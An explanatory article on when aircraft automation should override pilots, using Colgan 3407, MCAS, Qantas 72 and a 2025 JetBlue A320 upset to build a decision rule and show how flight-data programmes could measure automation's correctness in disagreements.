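On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop was slowing on its approach to Buffalo, New York. At 22:16:27, at a speed of 131 knots, its stick shaker warned of a stall and the autopilot disconnected. In steady flight the wing would have stalled at about 107 knots, according to the NTSB. The warning came early because the crew had set a switch that raised the warning speed for icing conditions.

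The captain should have lowered the nose and added power. He added power, but within half a second he also began to pull. A pull makes the wing carry more than the aircraft's weight, which raises the stalling speed. By the formula used earlier for the load-factor limit, a wing that stalls at 107 knots in level flight can carry this much at 125 knots:

n = (125 ÷ 107)² ≈ 1.4

The recorder showed a load factor of about 1.4, and the aircraft stalled at 125 knots.

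About seven seconds after the warning, the stick pusher activated. This device pushes the control column forward to lower the nose in a stall. It activated three times in all, and the captain pulled against it each time. The aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The NTSB attributed the captain's reaction to startle and confusion.

The pusher's command was correct, but a stronger pusher might not have saved the aircraft. It was set to activate at an angle of attack of 17.5°, but the wing had produced its greatest lift at about 13°. When the pusher first activated, the aircraft had already stalled and was rolling towards a bank of 105°. A hard limit that acted before the stall would have been more likely to save the aircraft. In simulations, a Q400 with more ice than the accident aircraft could still hold its altitude at the engine power the crew had set.

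Many other pilots might also have pulled back against the pusher. A Colgan instructor said that most pilots who were shown the pusher in a simulator tried to override it. Investigators put the share who pulled back at 75%, according to Wings' *Evidence pins crash on pilot errors*. But most of the Colgan pilots interviewed had never seen the pusher demonstrated, so training might reduce that figure. The NTSB's *Colgan Recommendations* (2022) include simulator training with the pusher for all airline pilots whose aircraft have one.

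### When the machine should have priority

Suppose a pilot and a machine disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let q be the chance that it is the machine. L1 is the loss from letting a wrong pilot win, and L2 is the loss from letting a wrong machine win. As in Inagaki's comparison for a rejected take-off, priority should go where the expected loss is smaller. Giving the machine priority is therefore better when q × L1 is greater than (1 − q) × L2, which means that

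q > L2 ÷ (L1 + L2)

The losses in this table are invented, and only their ratio within each row matters.

| Function | L1, if a wrong pilot wins | L2, if a wrong machine wins | Machine should have priority if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall protection in cruise | 100: the aircraft stalls | 5: a brief pitch-down injures people | 5% |
| Load-factor limit near a ridge | 20: the pull damages the structure | 100: the aircraft hits the ridge | 83% |
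| Original MCAS | 1: the column feels too light near a stall | 100: the aircraft crashes | 99% |
| Redesigned MCAS | 1: the column feels too light near a stall | 2: the pilot has to pull harder for a while | 67% |

On these figures, a stall protection that is wrong in most disagreements could still deserve priority, while the original MCAS would have had to be right almost every time to deserve it. Boeing's redesign made MCAS safer by using a second sensor, which raised q, and by limiting stabiliser movement, which reduced L2. Reducing L2 is the safer change because it helps even with unforeseen sensor errors.

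The rule cannot settle every conflict. At Nagoya the pilots were trying to land while the autopilots were in go-around mode, so knowing whose information was correct would not have determined which should have control.

### Why reliable automation can still be wrong in most disagreements

The share of disagreements in which the machine is right, q, is different from the machine's overall reliability. A machine may work correctly for millions of hours and still be wrong in most disagreements if pilots seldom oppose it when it is right.

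Let w be the number of disagreements per flight hour in which the machine is right, and f the number in which it is wrong. Then

q = w ÷ (w + f)

Qantas 72 gives a rough value for f of one event in 28 million hours, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. Nobody knows w for the A330, so the values of w below are only examples. If pilots wrongly oppose the protection once in a million hours, q is 97%, but it falls to 22% if they do so once in 100 million hours, even though the computers are equally reliable in both cases.

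The estimate of f is also imprecise because it rests on one event. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours. Even with w fixed at one per million hours, q could be anywhere from 83% to 99.9%.

The original MCAS probably had a low q. Boeing designed it for high angles of attack, which airliners seldom reach, so it was seldom needed. A modest number of sensor faults could therefore cause a large share of its activations.

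### Why accident files cannot supply q

An accident investigator usually sees a disagreement only if the wrong side won:

| | Machine was right | Machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wins | Possible accident, such as Colgan 3407 | Usually a safe landing, such as the Lion Air flight from Bali |
| Machine wins | Usually a safe landing that nobody investigates | Possible accident, such as Qantas 72 or Lion Air 610 |

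Suppose pilots and automation disagree 1,000 times in each of two fleets, and the automation is right 950 times. In the first fleet the automation always prevails, so any accidents from these disagreements come from the 50 cases in which it was wrong. In the second the pilot always prevails, so any accidents come from the other 950. Investigators would therefore find the automation at fault in every such accident in the first fleet and the pilot at fault in every one in the second, although the automation was right in 95% of disagreements in both.

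Accident files tend to make hard limits look bad on aircraft that have them, and pilots look bad on aircraft that let pilots override the automation. Comparing the number of Airbus accidents caused by false data with the number of stalls caused by pilots overriding a stick pusher would therefore not show which design is safer.

Successful interventions by pilots can go unnoticed too. The FAA and Boeing analysed the Lion Air flight from Bali using recorder data recovered after the next flight crashed. The ATSB describes a similar event on the Qantas 72 aircraft in September 2006, when the air data unit that later failed on that flight produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes. The computers appear to have filtered out the false data, with no reported effect on the flight path.

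None of the accident reports discussed so far describes a flight that clearly ended safely because a protection overruled the pilot. This is only weak evidence that such flights are rare, because an Airbus pilot who pulls the stick fully back to avoid a hill and clears it without stalling may leave nothing for an accident investigator to examine.

### Faults that strike together

Counting accidents also gives a misleading estimate of q when several of them share a cause. The two MAX crashes are strong evidence against the original MCAS, but they are not two independent tests of automation in general. Before October 2018, the same design had no fatal accidents.

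Sensors can fail together as well. Suppose each of three sensors has an undetected fault once in 100,000 hours. If the faults are independent and each lasts an hour, two sensors will be wrong at once about three times in 10 billion hours. But if one fault in a hundred has a cause, such as ice, that affects two sensors, the rate is about 1,000 times higher. Two sensors that are wrong in the same way can outvote the one that is right. Airbus had identified this possibility on the A330 and considered it extremely improbable.

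A whole fleet can also share a fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising from Cancún to Newark pitched down with its autopilot engaged. According to preliminary information in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds. JustHelicopters' *Passengers sue Airbus after sudden altitude drop on JetBlue flight* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people were hurt.

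Airbus told operators that one software version in the elevator and aileron computers was vulnerable to solar flares, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. In late November 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace affected computers across the A320 family. EASA warned of uncommanded elevator movement, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

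The cause is still in dispute. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus blame a switch from one computer to another, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The BEA also says in its notice that the pitch-down probably happened during such a switch. This explanation may be compatible with data corruption, which could conceivably have triggered the switch.

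On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot was correcting another computer's error and was not in conflict with the pilots, so the flight provides no evidence about q. It does show why a fleet's past record may not predict its future, because a software update can give hundreds of aircraft the same new fault.

### What flight-data programmes could measure

Many airlines routinely download and analyse recorder data from ordinary flights. These programmes could find disagreements that ended safely, which accident investigators rarely see. For each activation of a protection, an airline would need to record:

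- the reading from every sensor, before the computers average or reject any of them;
- the pilot's control input, the force behind it and how long it opposed the machine;
- the speed, pitch and load factor before and after.

Analysts would also need independent evidence of who was right. For angle of attack, a simple check is available. In steady flight with the wings level and little vertical wind,

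angle of attack ≈ pitch − climb angle

An aircraft in level cruise with its nose 2° above the horizon has an angle of attack of about 2°, so an angle-of-attack reading of 50.6° must be false. The ATSB listed comparing pitch with angle of attack among the features that could have prevented the Qantas upset or reduced its effect. The pitch reading would have to come from a different unit, because the faulty one was also sending wrong pitch data.

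Current flight recorders leave gaps in the data. The Q400's recorder did not store the position of the switch that made the stall warning come early, and the Saab 2000's did not store the force on the control column. The A330's recorder logged some changes in the flight control computers only every four seconds, although the first pitch-down command on Qantas 72 lasted less than two seconds.

The number of disagreements analysts need to observe depends on the threshold. If a stall protection deserves priority when it is right in more than 5% of disagreements, being right in both of two observed disagreements would be strong evidence in its favour. To show with 95% confidence that a function like the original MCAS was right more than 99% of the time, analysts would need 299 disagreements with no machine errors.

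That calculation assumes that the disagreements are independent and that analysts see all of them, or a fair sample. Airlines could pool their data to reach such numbers, but results from one software version might not apply to the next.

Flight data would also reveal more about q than about the losses. When a protection overrides a pilot and the aircraft lands safely, the recorder cannot show what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the pilot's inputs. Analysts could estimate L1 by replaying the flight in a simulator without the protection, if the simulator is accurate near a stall. The makers of the Q400 and its simulator warned that the simulator was not reliable once a pilot fought the stick pusher.
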